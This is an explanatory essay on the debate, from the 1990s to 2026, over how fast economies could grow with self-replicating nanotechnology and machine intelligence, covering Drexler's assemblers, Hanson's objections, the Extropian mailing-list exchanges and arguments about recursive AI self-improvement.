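# How fast economies could grow after nanotechnology and machine intelligence: the debate from the 1990s to 2026

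## The question and the terms it needs

During the 1990s a small circle of technologists, economists and science-fiction writers debated how fast the world economy could grow after the arrival of nanotechnology and machine intelligence. They used "nanotechnology" in its original and most ambitious sense, which was building things molecule by molecule with machines that could also build more machines. Machine intelligence meant software that can do the mental work people do. Production is limited by the supply of people, who take some twenty years to raise and train, and of equipment, which people design and run. Machines that could copy themselves and think might loosen both limits at once. Some in the debate expected output to multiply within a few years, while others expected change over decades, as with steam power and electricity.

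The usual measure is gross world product, the total market value of what the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In *Singularity*, an email to the other debaters, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used "explosive growth" to mean "sudden very rapid world economic growth", without specifying a rate. Most recent work defines it as growth of gross world product above 30% a year.

### Growth rates and doubling times

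A growth rate is the increase over a year as a share of the starting amount. The doubling time, which is often easier to picture, is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If g is the yearly growth rate written as a fraction, the doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g). An economy growing at 3% a year, roughly the world's pace in recent decades, doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in about 2.6 years.

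In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, a collection of abstracts of his papers, Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at 15 years over the century or so up to 1998, or growth of 4.7% a year. Growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings. That is about 50 years if the economy doubles every 15 years, 6.6 years if it doubles every two, and 3.3 years if it doubles every year.

| Doubling time | Growth over one year | Time for a tenfold rise |
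| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 years | 4.7% | 50 years |
| 4 years | 19% | 13 years |
| 2.6 years | 30% | 8.8 years |
| 2 years | 41% | 6.6 years |
| 1 year | 100% | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 3.3 months |

The four-year and one-month rows show the ends of a range that Hanson gave in 1998 for the economy's next doubling time if it shifts to a faster mode of growth. Doubling every four years would fall short of the 30% threshold, and a person could experience the change as a long boom, while doubling every month would make the economy thousands of times larger within a year.

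The table assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time can change. If the first doubling takes 15 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the tenfold rise takes about 27 years instead of 50, and output mathematically becomes infinite at year 30. No real quantity can become infinite, so growth can follow such a curve only until something interrupts it.

Output can also jump without a lasting change in its growth rate. An economy that grew tenfold in ten years and then went back to doubling every 15 years would have had a doubling time of about three years for that decade. People living through it would surely have called the growth explosive, but someone fitting a line through two centuries of data might see only a one-time step in the level of output.

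### Four things that can be fast

"Fast" has at least four meanings in this debate, and evidence about one of them can settle very little about the others.

The *arrival* of a technology is fast if the first working version comes soon. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose ideas were the subject of the 1998 debate, wrote in 1996 that computers would "probably attain superhuman power within the next thirty years." Besides predicting when this would happen, Vinge thought that the transition, once under way, would be extremely quick (a "hard takeoff", as opposed to a gradual "soft takeoff"). A reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

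The machines that some people expected from nanotechnology in the 1990s have not appeared, but how fast an economy would grow if it had them remains an open question. Cosma Shalizi, now a statistician, began the online notebook *Nanotechnology* in 1995 expecting molecule-sized machines, built atom by atom, to transform the world. Shalizi had dropped that belief by 2004. In July 2026 he added that molecular technology exists and keeps improving but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines", a reference to the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of such machines.

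*Improvement* is the rate at which a technology gets better or cheaper once it exists. Computers are the standard example. In the 1990s, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every two years. At that pace it increases 180-fold in fifteen years, while the world economy, on Hanson's figure, doubles. One kind of product can therefore improve very rapidly while the overall economy grows at an ordinary rate.

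*Productive capacity* is the most an economy could make with the machines, labour, materials and knowledge it has. Self-copying machines affect this most directly, because they add to the stock of machines without anyone having to build more. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of such designs, describes a molecular machine Drexler imagined in 1986 that would copy itself in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. That time applies to a single device already supplied with everything it needs. An economy also contains mines, power lines, ports and houses, and its capacity doubles only when enough of those have doubled too.

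*Measured output* is what firms and governments actually produce, valued at market prices. It can lag behind capacity because factories lack buyers or permits and stand idle, or because people want only so much of any one thing. If a household spends 1% of its budget on bread and bread becomes free, the household is better off by about 1%, however many loaves the bakery could make.

The debaters disagreed about whether this last quantity was the right one to watch. The Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2*, an essay from Drexler's circle, proposed measuring the upheaval by the growth rate of the world economy, arguing that smarter people and smarter machines matter because they are more productive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, rejected economic growth as a yardstick in his 1998 exchange with Hanson. On his view, a laboratory full of brilliant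 machines would be an enormous event even before it changed what anyone could buy, whereas an economist would not yet see much significance in it.

### The machines, and what they do to work

An *assembler* is a proposed machine, far too small to see, that builds things by placing molecules precisely. The Foresight Institute's nanotechnology glossary defines it as a general-purpose device that guides chemical reactions by positioning molecules. The ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells according to instructions from the genes, is a partial model from nature. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's version as more like a factory smaller than a cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms on the outside to build copies of itself.

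Those replicas were central to the economic hopes, but a machine that can build things can't necessarily copy itself. The same glossary uses *replicator* for a system that can build copies of itself when it has raw materials and energy. A bacterium is one. The glossary also lists a *limited assembler*, which can make only certain products. An assembler restricted to making water filters, for example, would be useful but could not copy itself. In the debate over growth, "assembler" nearly always means the kind that can also copy itself.

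*Machine intelligence* covers software that people design by hand, software that learns from data, and software copied from a brain. Its effect on growth depends on the work it can do, so a program that could take over an accountant's job, from sorting receipts to disputing a tax bill, would qualify, but one that only adds up a column of figures would not.

An *upload* is a person's mind running as software after a detailed scan of the brain. In *California Dreamin'*, the historian Patrick McCray traces the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal's 1929 book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, and notes that the faster computers of the 1990s made it look possible to enthusiasts. For economic purposes, an upload is a worker whom an employer can duplicate. If a bridge engineer were scanned, the upload would know what the engineer knew that day, and anyone with enough computers could run a thousand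 copies of it by the evening. As early as 1994, Hanson asked what would happen if uploading came before anyone learned to write a human-level intelligence from scratch.

Economists classify machines by how they affect workers. A machine is a *complement* to a worker if it makes the worker's own work more valuable, as drawing software did for architects. It is a *substitute* if it can take over the work, as automatic exchanges did with telephone operators. The same machine can be both, as the word processor was when it helped lawyers and replaced their typists. Hanson draws this distinction in the abstract of his October 1998 paper on machine intelligence. It matters for growth because output still depends on the number of people available when machines are complements, whereas with good enough substitutes a firm can build more machines instead of hiring more people.

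### The people and places

Much of the argument took place in California or by email with people there. Drexler, born in 1955, came to nanotechnology from the campaign for space colonies. While a student at MIT, he was a research assistant to Gerard O'Neill, the physicist who led that campaign. In 1986 he published *Engines of Creation*, a book for non-specialists, and co-founded the nonprofit Foresight Institute in Palo Alto with his wife, Christine Peterson.

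McCray writes that Drexler and Peterson recruited first among space enthusiasts and then among Silicon Valley programmers, some of whom gave a few thousand dollars after their companies went public. Mitch Kapor, a founder of the software firm Lotus, was another early donor. Peterson thought programmers liked the idea that they "could do with atoms what you can do with bits." Academic scientists were less receptive, and one Stanford engineering professor said in 1991 that Drexler was too far out to take seriously.

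The Extropians were a looser group who coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy and hoped to live forever. Their president was Max More, an English philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles. One of the founders recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students with no money had started the Extropy Institute. The group met mainly on the institute's email list, which More's *Nextropians* dates to 1991 or 1992.

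McClellan (1995) profiled them for the *Observer* in *The Tomorrow People*. At the time, the institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment. It had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the list. Its magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to the essay *The Extropian Creed*. McClellan considered Hanson the foremost of the magazine's thinkers.

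By 1998 Hanson held a research post at Berkeley's School of Public Health. That June he published *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, a paper on what explosive growth would require. Nick Bostrom, a young Swedish philosopher, announced the paper to the Extropians in *Volume 2 of the JTH!*, an email about the new issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and asked for comments.

"Singularity" was Vinge's term. He had used it in talks since the 1980s and set it out in a 1993 article. In 1998 he summarized it as two propositions, neither of them about output or growth rates: that superhuman intelligence could plausibly appear if technical progress continued for some years more, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than any before. He did not mean that anything would become infinite, and he conceded that the name misled people about this.

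In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explained that conversations about the idea tended to wander too widely to test it. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words each, according to *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, the notice he sent to the Extropians list on 17 August. Thirteen people commented, including Hanson. Vinge answered them one by one, and an open debate followed on the list from 6 to 20 September.

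Besides Hanson, Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky, the thirteen included the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford and the novelist David Brin. Damien Broderick had written a popular book on the singularity, *The Spike*. Michael Nielsen worked on quantum computing, and Anders Sandberg was a Swedish transhumanist interested in how technologies spread. The other four were Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. Hal Finney was on the invitation list and joined once the debate opened. He was a programmer who had helped with the early development of the encryption program PGP, according to CryptoCoinsNews.

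Several people whose views would have helped sent no comment, including Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the statistician I. J. Good, who had proposed in 1965 that intelligent machines would design better ones. Two well-known economists on the list, Brad DeLong and Hal Varian, did not comment either, so Hanson was the only economist among the thirteen. On 18 September, with two days left, Hanson was still asking whether those who spoke of a "strong singularity" all meant the same thing by it, and why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent analysis that had been through editorial review.

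## Why self-replicating machines might, or might not, multiply output quickly

Much of the case for explosive growth from nanotechnology goes back to Drexler's 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. The argument has three premises: assemblers can copy themselves quickly, they can make almost anything, and engineers can finish many product designs before the first assembler works. If all three hold, a country could go from one working assembler to a new industrial base about as fast as it could supply the raw materials.

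### From one assembler to a ton of them

Drexler derived his copying time of 1,000 seconds from the number of atoms in the machine and the speed at which it could place them, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. A fast enzyme processes almost a million molecules a second, and he assumed that an assembler could place atoms at about that rate. Its arm would be some fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could move that much faster, so a million movements a second would be slow for it. The arms, the tape reader that supplies instructions, the chemical processors and a simple computer would together contain fewer than 150 million atoms. Drexler assumed a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, roughly the time a bacterium needs under good conditions.

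If every copy immediately starts copying itself, the number of machines after t seconds is 2^(t/1,000). Ten hours contain 36 intervals of 1,000 seconds, and 2^36 is about 68.7 billion. A machine made of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the whole population would weigh 1.4 milligrams. It would reach a ton after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day". Thirty more doublings, lasting eight hours and twenty minutes, would turn the ton into a billion tons.

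The conclusion depends much less on Drexler's exact figures than on the supply of chemicals. If the arm worked a thousand times more slowly, each copy would take eleven and a half days and the first ton would arrive after about two years, which would still be remarkably fast for a new industry. But Drexler imagined his replicator floating in "a bottle of chemicals", and making a ton of replicators would use up at least a ton of chemicals. The chemical supply would therefore soon limit growth unless the machines could also build chemical plants.

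The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall analysed a simple version of this trade-off in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*. Let s be the number of assembly steps needed to build the machine, n the number of arms or similar units it has, and a the number of steps each performs per second. The copying time is then g = s ÷ (n × a). Drexler's figures of one billion steps and one arm performing one million steps per second give a copying time of 1,000 seconds. Doubling the number of arms saves no time if it also doubles the number of assembly steps. Equipment for refining ore or collecting sunlight increases s without adding arms, so a machine that supplies itself will copy more slowly than one supplied with prepared chemicals.

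Living things seem to follow the same pattern. Nick Szabo, another computer scientist in the Extropians' circle, observed in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because each lives off the surrounding food web. He suggested that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which reproduces slowly, and wrote that "generality vs. speed is probably a fundamental tradeoff."

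Drexler himself gave up the free-floating replicator. In a letter opening the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he wrote that further study had shown such machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient. He now proposed desktop factories, and estimated that one weighing 10 kilograms could make 10 kilograms of products "in hours or less". Since the products could include more factories, their number could still grow exponentially. If each factory copied itself every five hours, one would become a billion in about six days. Building them would take some 11 million tons of raw materials, which would cost about $11 billion at Drexler's price of a dollar a kilogram. Many countries spend more than that on roads, but no single new industry receives 11 million tons of material in six days.

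### Making almost anything, from designs already on file

Fast copying alone wouldn't transform an economy. Bacteria already double about as quickly as Drexler's replicator was supposed to, and drug companies use them to make insulin. But bacteria make too narrow a range of things to have visibly affected the growth of world output.

Drexler's argument therefore required assemblers to be general-purpose. He claimed that they could build nearly anything the laws of nature allow, and in 2006 he compared them with computers. Fifty years earlier, he wrote, people would have laughed at the idea that one machine could replace a typewriter, a calculator, a darkroom and a record player. A computer can do all of those jobs by arranging bits, and he expected molecular machines to arrange matter with similar freedom. A manufacturer with such a machine could switch from bicycles to solar panels without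 spending three years on a new plant.

Someone would still have to design each product before self-replicating machines could make it. Drexler's answer was "design-ahead", which meant using known science to design things that nobody yet has the tools to build. An engineer can calculate whether a molecular bearing would turn smoothly years before anyone can make one. If engineers did this for motors, computers and weapons, the designs would be ready when the first assembler worked, and the usual delay between a new tool and its products would mostly disappear.

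Experience since then counts against this premise. In 2004, eighteen years after the book appeared, Freitas and Merkle reported that researchers had worked on parts of an assembler but nobody had completely designed one. They thought a coordinated team could do it in some years. If even the most important device had not been fully designed, a library of designs for it to make was further away still. This is unsurprising, because few people will pay an engineer to design goods for a factory that may not exist for decades. That could change if assemblers began to look imminent and design work attracted much more money.

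### The military worry

Drexler cared about speed largely because of war. In *Engines of Creation* he warned that the first state to develop the technology might quickly build a decisive military force. In 2003 he argued that, in a competitive world, a country's failure to develop it "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament."

If two countries obtain self-copying weapons factories six months apart, the leader's advantage depends on how fast the factories multiply. If their number doubles every year, the leader has 1.4 times its original number when the follower starts. If it doubles every week, the leader has 67 million times as many, or as many as its materials allow. Countries have often acquired new weapons years apart, but the leader usually needed years to produce them in quantity. In a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives, Mark Gubrud added that self-replicating military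 production would be unstable between roughly equal powers, because each would feel pressure to strike before the other's factories multiplied.

Hanson doubted that the transition would be "as sudden as Drexler fears" in his contribution to "Nanarchy", a 1994 forum on automated police and defence in *Extropy*, the Extropians' magazine. His abstract, in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, records this doubt and his fear of trying to solve politics with "nano-robots to rule us all". Drexler, Szabo, Finney and Dinkelacker also contributed to the forum, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page on the magazine.

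Hanson spelled out the objection much later, in *My Critique of Drexler*, a blog post written 27 years after *Engines of Creation*. He admired Drexler's engineering and agreed that physical law permits vastly better factories. But he found no argument in Drexler's work that they would arrive suddenly, except that the finished technology would do many things quickly. He pointed out that jet aircraft can circle the world in a couple of days, but this did not mean that the first nation with any industry could conquer the world. Many technologies came between the first mills and the jet, and competitors acquired those too.

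### The 1996 argument about feedback

The fullest exchange on pace was a September 1996 thread on the Extropians list, *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*. List member Dan Clemmensen expected that making nearly anything locally would become cheaper than shipping it from a central factory. Anyone with a design, some matter and some energy could then leave the global economy and live lavishly. He thought a new economy trading in those three things might emerge, but too late to prevent a "complete meltdown" of the old one.

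Hanson (1996) asked, "Why would it be that fast?" He also doubted that dropping out would be so attractive. Dropouts would need land and sunlight, which might run short if uploads multiplied, and their lives might be very poor compared with those of people who stayed. He noted that anyone could already live as a mountain man with a gun and a flashlight, which wouldn't be a bad life by historical standards.

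Clemmensen asked instead what would limit the speed, given that each generation of the technology would help make a better one. Hanson replied on 23 September that he accepted the feedback, but that it implied "only change at some speed". A savings account also has feedback, since interest earns interest, but at 1% a year it takes 70 years to double. To argue for a fast explosion, Clemmensen had to show that each cycle of improvement would be short. Hanson thought it would be long, because people would have to imagine, design, test, tune and market each product, and because the machines were very complex.

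Peter McCluskey, who later commented on Vinge, saw no sign of a sudden change in feedback either. He thought expecting the first assemblers to be general-purpose and easy to program was as silly as expecting the first computer to run Smalltalk, a sophisticated programming language that came decades later. He expected that chemistry would allow only some structures and that engineers would learn the limits by trial and error.

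Clemmensen (1996) accepted that the first assembler would be crude. But he argued that it could help build its successor, which the first computer could not do, so trial and error would go much faster.

Clemmensen's contrast is fair for the first computer, but other tools have long helped to make their successors. Machinists have used lathes to make better lathes for two centuries, and chip designers have used computers to design better chips for decades. Computers improved very rapidly in that time, but the economy as a whole did not speed up to match. In both cases people still had to decide what to build and find out why it failed. Faster fabrication shortens only the fabrication stage of each design cycle. If a cycle lasts two years and fabrication takes six months of it, instant fabrication would shorten the cycle to eighteen months.

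It is harder to judge whether testing would remain slow. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter of a popular book on nanotechnology, contrasts spaceflight, where trying a new idea can take years or even decades, with software, where it can take minutes. An assembler that could build a prototype over lunch would bring spacecraft development somewhat closer to the speed of software. But large programs still take years to write, even though programmers can test a change in minutes. Some tests also can't be sped up. A doctor who wants to know whether an implant lasts ten years has to wait ten years or trust a simulation.

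### How much of the economy is production?

In the same reply, Hanson argued that the gain would be limited. He wrote that production, including the labour to run it, took only about 15% of US output, adding "(I think)" to the figure. The rest went on work such as inventing products, retooling for them and selling them, and on services like medicine and schooling, none of which an assembler would do.

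Suppose the figure is right and production becomes completely free. Of every 100 workers and machines, the 15 no longer needed for production can join the 85 doing everything else. If they are as useful there as the original 85, the economy can do 100 ÷ 85 times as much as before, a rise of about 18%. In general, freeing a share s of the economy's resources for other work multiplies output by 1 ÷ (1 − s).

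| Share of resources that production frees | Rise in output once they move elsewhere |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% |
| 15% | 18% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% (tenfold output) |

An 18% gain would equal several years of normal growth, but even if it all came in one year, growth would fall short of the 30% threshold. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.6 percentage points to annual growth, and only for those ten years. Machinists who become nurses or salespeople may also do their new jobs poorly at first, which would reduce or delay the gain.

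The calculation covers only goods that people already buy, but assemblers might also make new ones. Drexler's list for a desktop factory included a package of a trillion cell-sized medical devices. Someone with cancer might pay half a year's income for such a package, while the saving on the pills it replaced would be trivial. The benefits of new goods can exceed anything in the table, but they might not show up in gross world product. If competition pushed the price of the package down to a few dollars, statisticians would record a few dollars of output unless they adjusted for its quality.

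Cheap equipment could also help the other 85% of the economy. Drexler estimated that a solar-electric sheet would cost about one cent per square metre to make, and a laptop with a billion processors about a dime. Cheap power and tools would make many workers more productive, but a clinic with free scanners would still need someone to examine patients.

Computers matter more, because they might do some of that remaining work. If very cheap computers ran software that took over half of the other 85%, they would free 57.5% of the economy's resources and output would rise 2.4-fold. If they left people only a tenth of the original work, output would rise tenfold. But cheap hardware doesn't by itself provide such software. Hanson similarly told Clemmensen that the effortless life of a nanotechnology dropout would need intelligent machines, and so did not describe early nanotechnology.

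Hanson's 15% is a good argument against expecting explosive growth simply from making today's goods cheaply. But it doesn't limit how fast an economy could grow if machines also did the designing, testing and selling.

### Who would pay, and how prices might fall

In January 2000 members of the list discussed the subject again, this time from the investor's side. Broderick was revising *The Spike* and wanted a realistic path to assemblers. He worried that investing in a machine that makes everything cheap would be like investing in one that could "counterfeit money, or turn lead into gold", because success would make the return worthless.

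In the thread *The economics of transition to nanotech*, Dan Fabulich (2000) thought the first assembler would come from pure research. Governments spend billions on particle colliders that nobody expects to make a profit, he argued, and some university department would build an assembler just to see whether it could. After that, he wrote, "we just need the first assembler to get the rest." He assumed the rapid spread that Hanson and McCluskey had disputed, but one crude, half-reliable assembler in a laboratory might do very little.

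Hanson argued in the thread (2000) that ordinary companies would pay to develop a general manufacturing machine. Industry would certainly develop a cheap way to turn lead into gold, he wrote, because the first firm to do so would make a fortune before the price collapsed. De Beers, which then dominated the diamond trade, might be able to suppress a machine that turned oil into diamonds by buying up the patents. But no company dominated manufacturing in that way, so stopping a general manufacturing machine would take at least as much cooperation between states as the effort to limit nuclear weapons.

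Hanson's reasoning also implies that a sudden military or commercial advantage is less likely. If many firms finance the work because each intermediate step is profitable, they are likely to reach the last step at similar times. A secret government project would be more likely to produce a long lead.

The United States launched a multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, but most of the money did not go to molecular manufacturing. Drexler complained in his 2006 letter that the initiative's organisers had refused to spend "one dime" on it. Much of the funding supported work on particles, coatings and other small-scale materials, which researchers had begun to call nanotechnology too.

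Yudkowsky expected superhuman intelligence to change the world abruptly, but in July 2000 he suggested that nanotechnology might not do so (quoted in Hanson 2000, *No nanotech before AI*). He reasoned that engineers might have to assemble anything more complicated than plain diamond painstakingly, watching for errors, and automate the work later. The first products might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, too much for anything except computers, with the price dropping tenfold every year or so. Hanson replied that this view was already popular among the nanotechnology people at the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in the US.

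On these figures, "gradually" would still be quick. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would drop from a thousand dollars a gram (a million dollars a kilogram) to a dollar a kilogram in six years. Starting from a million dollars a gram, it would take nine. But businesses would have several years' warning, and the early effects would be small, because at a million dollars a gram a manufacturer might build processors this way but not chairs.

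### Hanson's five assumptions

In 1996 Hanson complained that people made too many claims of the form "with nanotech, X will happen". That October, in a thread titled *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, he told another list member that "Not all nano is equal" and that some abilities would come before others. He set out those abilities in a 2003 paper for a government workshop on the social effects of nanotechnology, later published in the proceedings as *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*. Each of the paper's assumptions adds to the ones before it.

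| Assumption | Meaning | Main economic effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want | Smaller, cheaper computers and sensors, perhaps medical implants |
| General plants | Plants that make many products from few inputs displace most specialised plants | Cheaper retooling, more variety, faster product changes |
| Local production | Small general plants in or near homes dominate manufacturing | Transport and factory labour mostly vanish as costs |
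| Over-capacity | Local plants are so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle | Design, marketing and regulation make up most of the cost of goods |
| Self-reproduction | A local plant can copy itself in much less than a year | A possible large and sudden advantage for the first to succeed |

A specialised machine usually makes its one product faster, and with less energy and material, than a general-purpose machine could. General-purpose computers overcame a similar handicap because mass production made them cheap and because writing a program was usually easier than building a special device. General-purpose factories would need comparable advantages. Local production would be harder still, because a household's machine would have to run, and diagnose and repair its own faults, almost without human help.

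The 15% argument applies again if there is over-capacity. Most home computers sit idle most of the time, and their owners don't mind because the machines are cheap. If factories were like that, making more of them would add almost nothing to output. People would pay for designs, as they do for music and software, and Hanson imagined companies selling "lifestyle packages" that took most of a customer's income for access to a wide range of clothes, furniture, food and cars. Such an economy could have enormous productive capacity and still grow only as fast as people invented things worth making.

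Hanson called self-reproduction one possible route to over-capacity, and perhaps a quick one, but ordinary factories might also produce cheap general plants by the million. He thought the size of the first self-copier's advantage would depend on costs just beforehand. For example, if a self-copying plant could make a drone for $10 while rivals still paid $10,000, its owner would have an overwhelming advantage, but the advantage would be slight if ordinary general plants had already brought the price down to $12. How suddenly the advantage came would depend on the copying time, how far ahead the first group was, and whether product designs were available (Drexler's "design-ahead").

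Hanson considered the radical scenarios less likely than the conservative ones, but worth studying because their consequences would be larger. Atomic precision alone gives no reason to expect rapid growth, and even someone who accepts all five scenarios has at most a reason to expect manufacturing capacity to rise rapidly.

### Whether anyone can build one

Chemists disputed whether such machines could work at all. In a 2003 exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against "molecular assemblers"*, Drexler challenged Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley had argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat to fit around a single atom and too sticky to let go of it. Drexler replied that his machines needed no such fingers, because they would position reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley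 objected that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes, and that controlling where molecules met would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley responded that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably very short. If the list is short, Drexler's machine might work but make too few kinds of things to matter much to the economy.

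The letters did not settle the question. Drexler thought they showed that Smalley had refuted only popular misconceptions. He welcomed a 2006 review by the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. But as he quotes it, the committee found that the performance of such systems could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and it called for experiments. Szabo raised a different doubt, about self-copying in particular. He argued that building with only a few kinds of atom simplifies the design problem but leaves fewer possible designs, and that perhaps none of them can copy itself in practice.

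As of 2026 nobody has built an assembler or a desktop nanofactory. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle thought it plausible that this would take one to two decades, and the second decade ended in 2024. Most of the estimates they knew of ranged from one to four decades, so the longest of those extend to 2044. Precise molecular construction has advanced by other means. By 2006, according to Drexler, researchers could design DNA strands that folded and linked into million-atom structures, and could design and make one in a working day. This work partly satisfies Hanson's first assumption but none of the others.

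In a note of July 2026, Shalizi observed that even people whom Drexler inspired had ended up with methods that were "wet, stochastic and dirty", closer to chemistry than to tiny rigid machines. He expects powerful molecular technologies, but thinks they will probably resemble biology more than clockwork. If he is right, they may copy themselves as easily as yeast does but be unable to make products such as cars.

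In *My Critique of Drexler*, Hanson guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way to full nanotechnology since 1986, with no noticeable acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go. A steady pace would imply 63 to 243 more years. He asked experts for better estimates. One reader replied that his guess seemed accurate if human minds did the work, but that sophisticated machine intelligence could make it reasonable to expect acceleration.

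## Whether machine intelligence would speed up its own improvement

The reader who answered Hanson was drawing on an older idea, that machines able to do research could also do research on better machines. I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that somebody would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

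Good explained why one improvement might lead to another, but not why the improvements would come quickly. His reasoning would hold even if each machine took fifty years to design a successor that was 1% better.

Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that machine intelligence would speed up its own improvement. He reasoned that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster than brains do would speed up progress again. That progress would include building more intelligent machines, so each generation would arrive sooner than the last. Vinge imagined a "Post-Human era" within a month or two of the first superhuman machine, or even within a day or two.

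Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in some deeper way. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog experience, would reach any human insight. In the 1998 discussion, Alexander Chislenko similarly wrote that if programmers could already model a small insect, a million times more memory and speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects." Faster hardware can start a loop of self-improvement only if the software running on it can already do research.

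### Recursive Moore's law

Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* gave a numerical example of the loop. Under Moore's law, computer performance had long been doubling about every two years. Yudkowsky supposed that computers as able as human researchers took over the research behind these doublings. Their first doubling would take two years. Running twice as fast, they would do the next two years' worth of research in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The intervals of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years add up to four years, when computing speed would become infinite.

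Hanson quoted this passage on 18 September 1998 as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He took Yudkowsky to mean that hardware improves in proportion to the thinking behind it, whether by all of humanity or only by hardware researchers. Hanson thought the record fitted neither version. The world's population had tripled since 1930 with no matching change in hardware's doubling time. The doubling time had not fallen in proportion to the number of hardware researchers either, and he doubted that hiring twice as many next year would halve it. He asked whether anyone had figures.

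Damien Sullivan objected that computers were already helping to speed up their own improvement. Yudkowsky had credited Moore's law to "constant, unenhanced minds", but engineers used each generation of computers to lay out and simulate the next. Sullivan doubted that they could have designed the chips of the time in two years without that help. He could see why this feedback would produce exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, but not why it would produce faster-than-exponential growth.

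Yudkowsky replied that the calculation was an illustration of feedback, not a technical argument. He agreed that it did not describe a plausible future, because nobody could justify extending the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. But he considered it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

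Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, based his main argument on a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite its own code. He described how power (the hardware available), efficiency (how much intelligence the program gets from that hardware) and intelligence itself interact. A more intelligent program can write more efficient code, which frees hardware for more intelligence. Suppose a clumsy seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a brain. If it rewrites itself to be as efficient as a brain, its old abilities will take up only 1% of the hardware, leaving 99% for new ones. Yudkowsky expected such a program to get stuck until it understood its own overall design, and then to pass human intelligence in a "sharp snap upwards".

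He replied to Hanson the next day, arguing that the improvement would be sudden. Each gain in intelligence either makes the program efficient enough to keep improving itself or it doesn't, so a slow, steady climb would require an unlikely balance. He admitted that he was guessing where the program would get stuck. With exactly the wrong amount of hardware, it might even stall at human level, though he thought the stall would last ten years at most. He later estimated that the singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first AI with superhuman technological abilities.

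Hanson asked Yudkowsky which other cases of growing intelligence he would accept as evidence, and suggested evolution, cities, scientific progress and existing learning programs. Yudkowsky thought these comparisons were misleading because nothing in nature redesigns itself the way a seed AI would. Hanson then asked him to put numbers on "rapidly" and "self-sustaining". He also found "a billion times human power" unclear, since computers already beat people at arithmetic by that much. He proposed judging intelligence by the ability to solve real problems, and measuring that ability by the income a thinker could earn.

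### Why the next improvement might be harder

In his comment on Vinge, Hanson questioned a picture that he thought many people had in mind, in which an engineer makes itself 1% smarter and then does the same job again a little faster. If the job always stays equally hard, the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. But engineers normally make the easiest improvements first. Schools likewise teach the most valuable concepts first, and extra years of schooling eventually add less to what a student can produce. Hanson observed that computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because their design tasks had become harder too.

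He also argued that a single gain in speed raises output once but does not make it grow faster afterwards. If faster computers halved the cost of all calculation, and this let the economy make 20% more, output would rise by 20% and then grow at its old rate. This is a good reply to anyone who infers permanently faster growth from one faster machine, but Good and Vinge expected a series of gains, each helping to produce the next.

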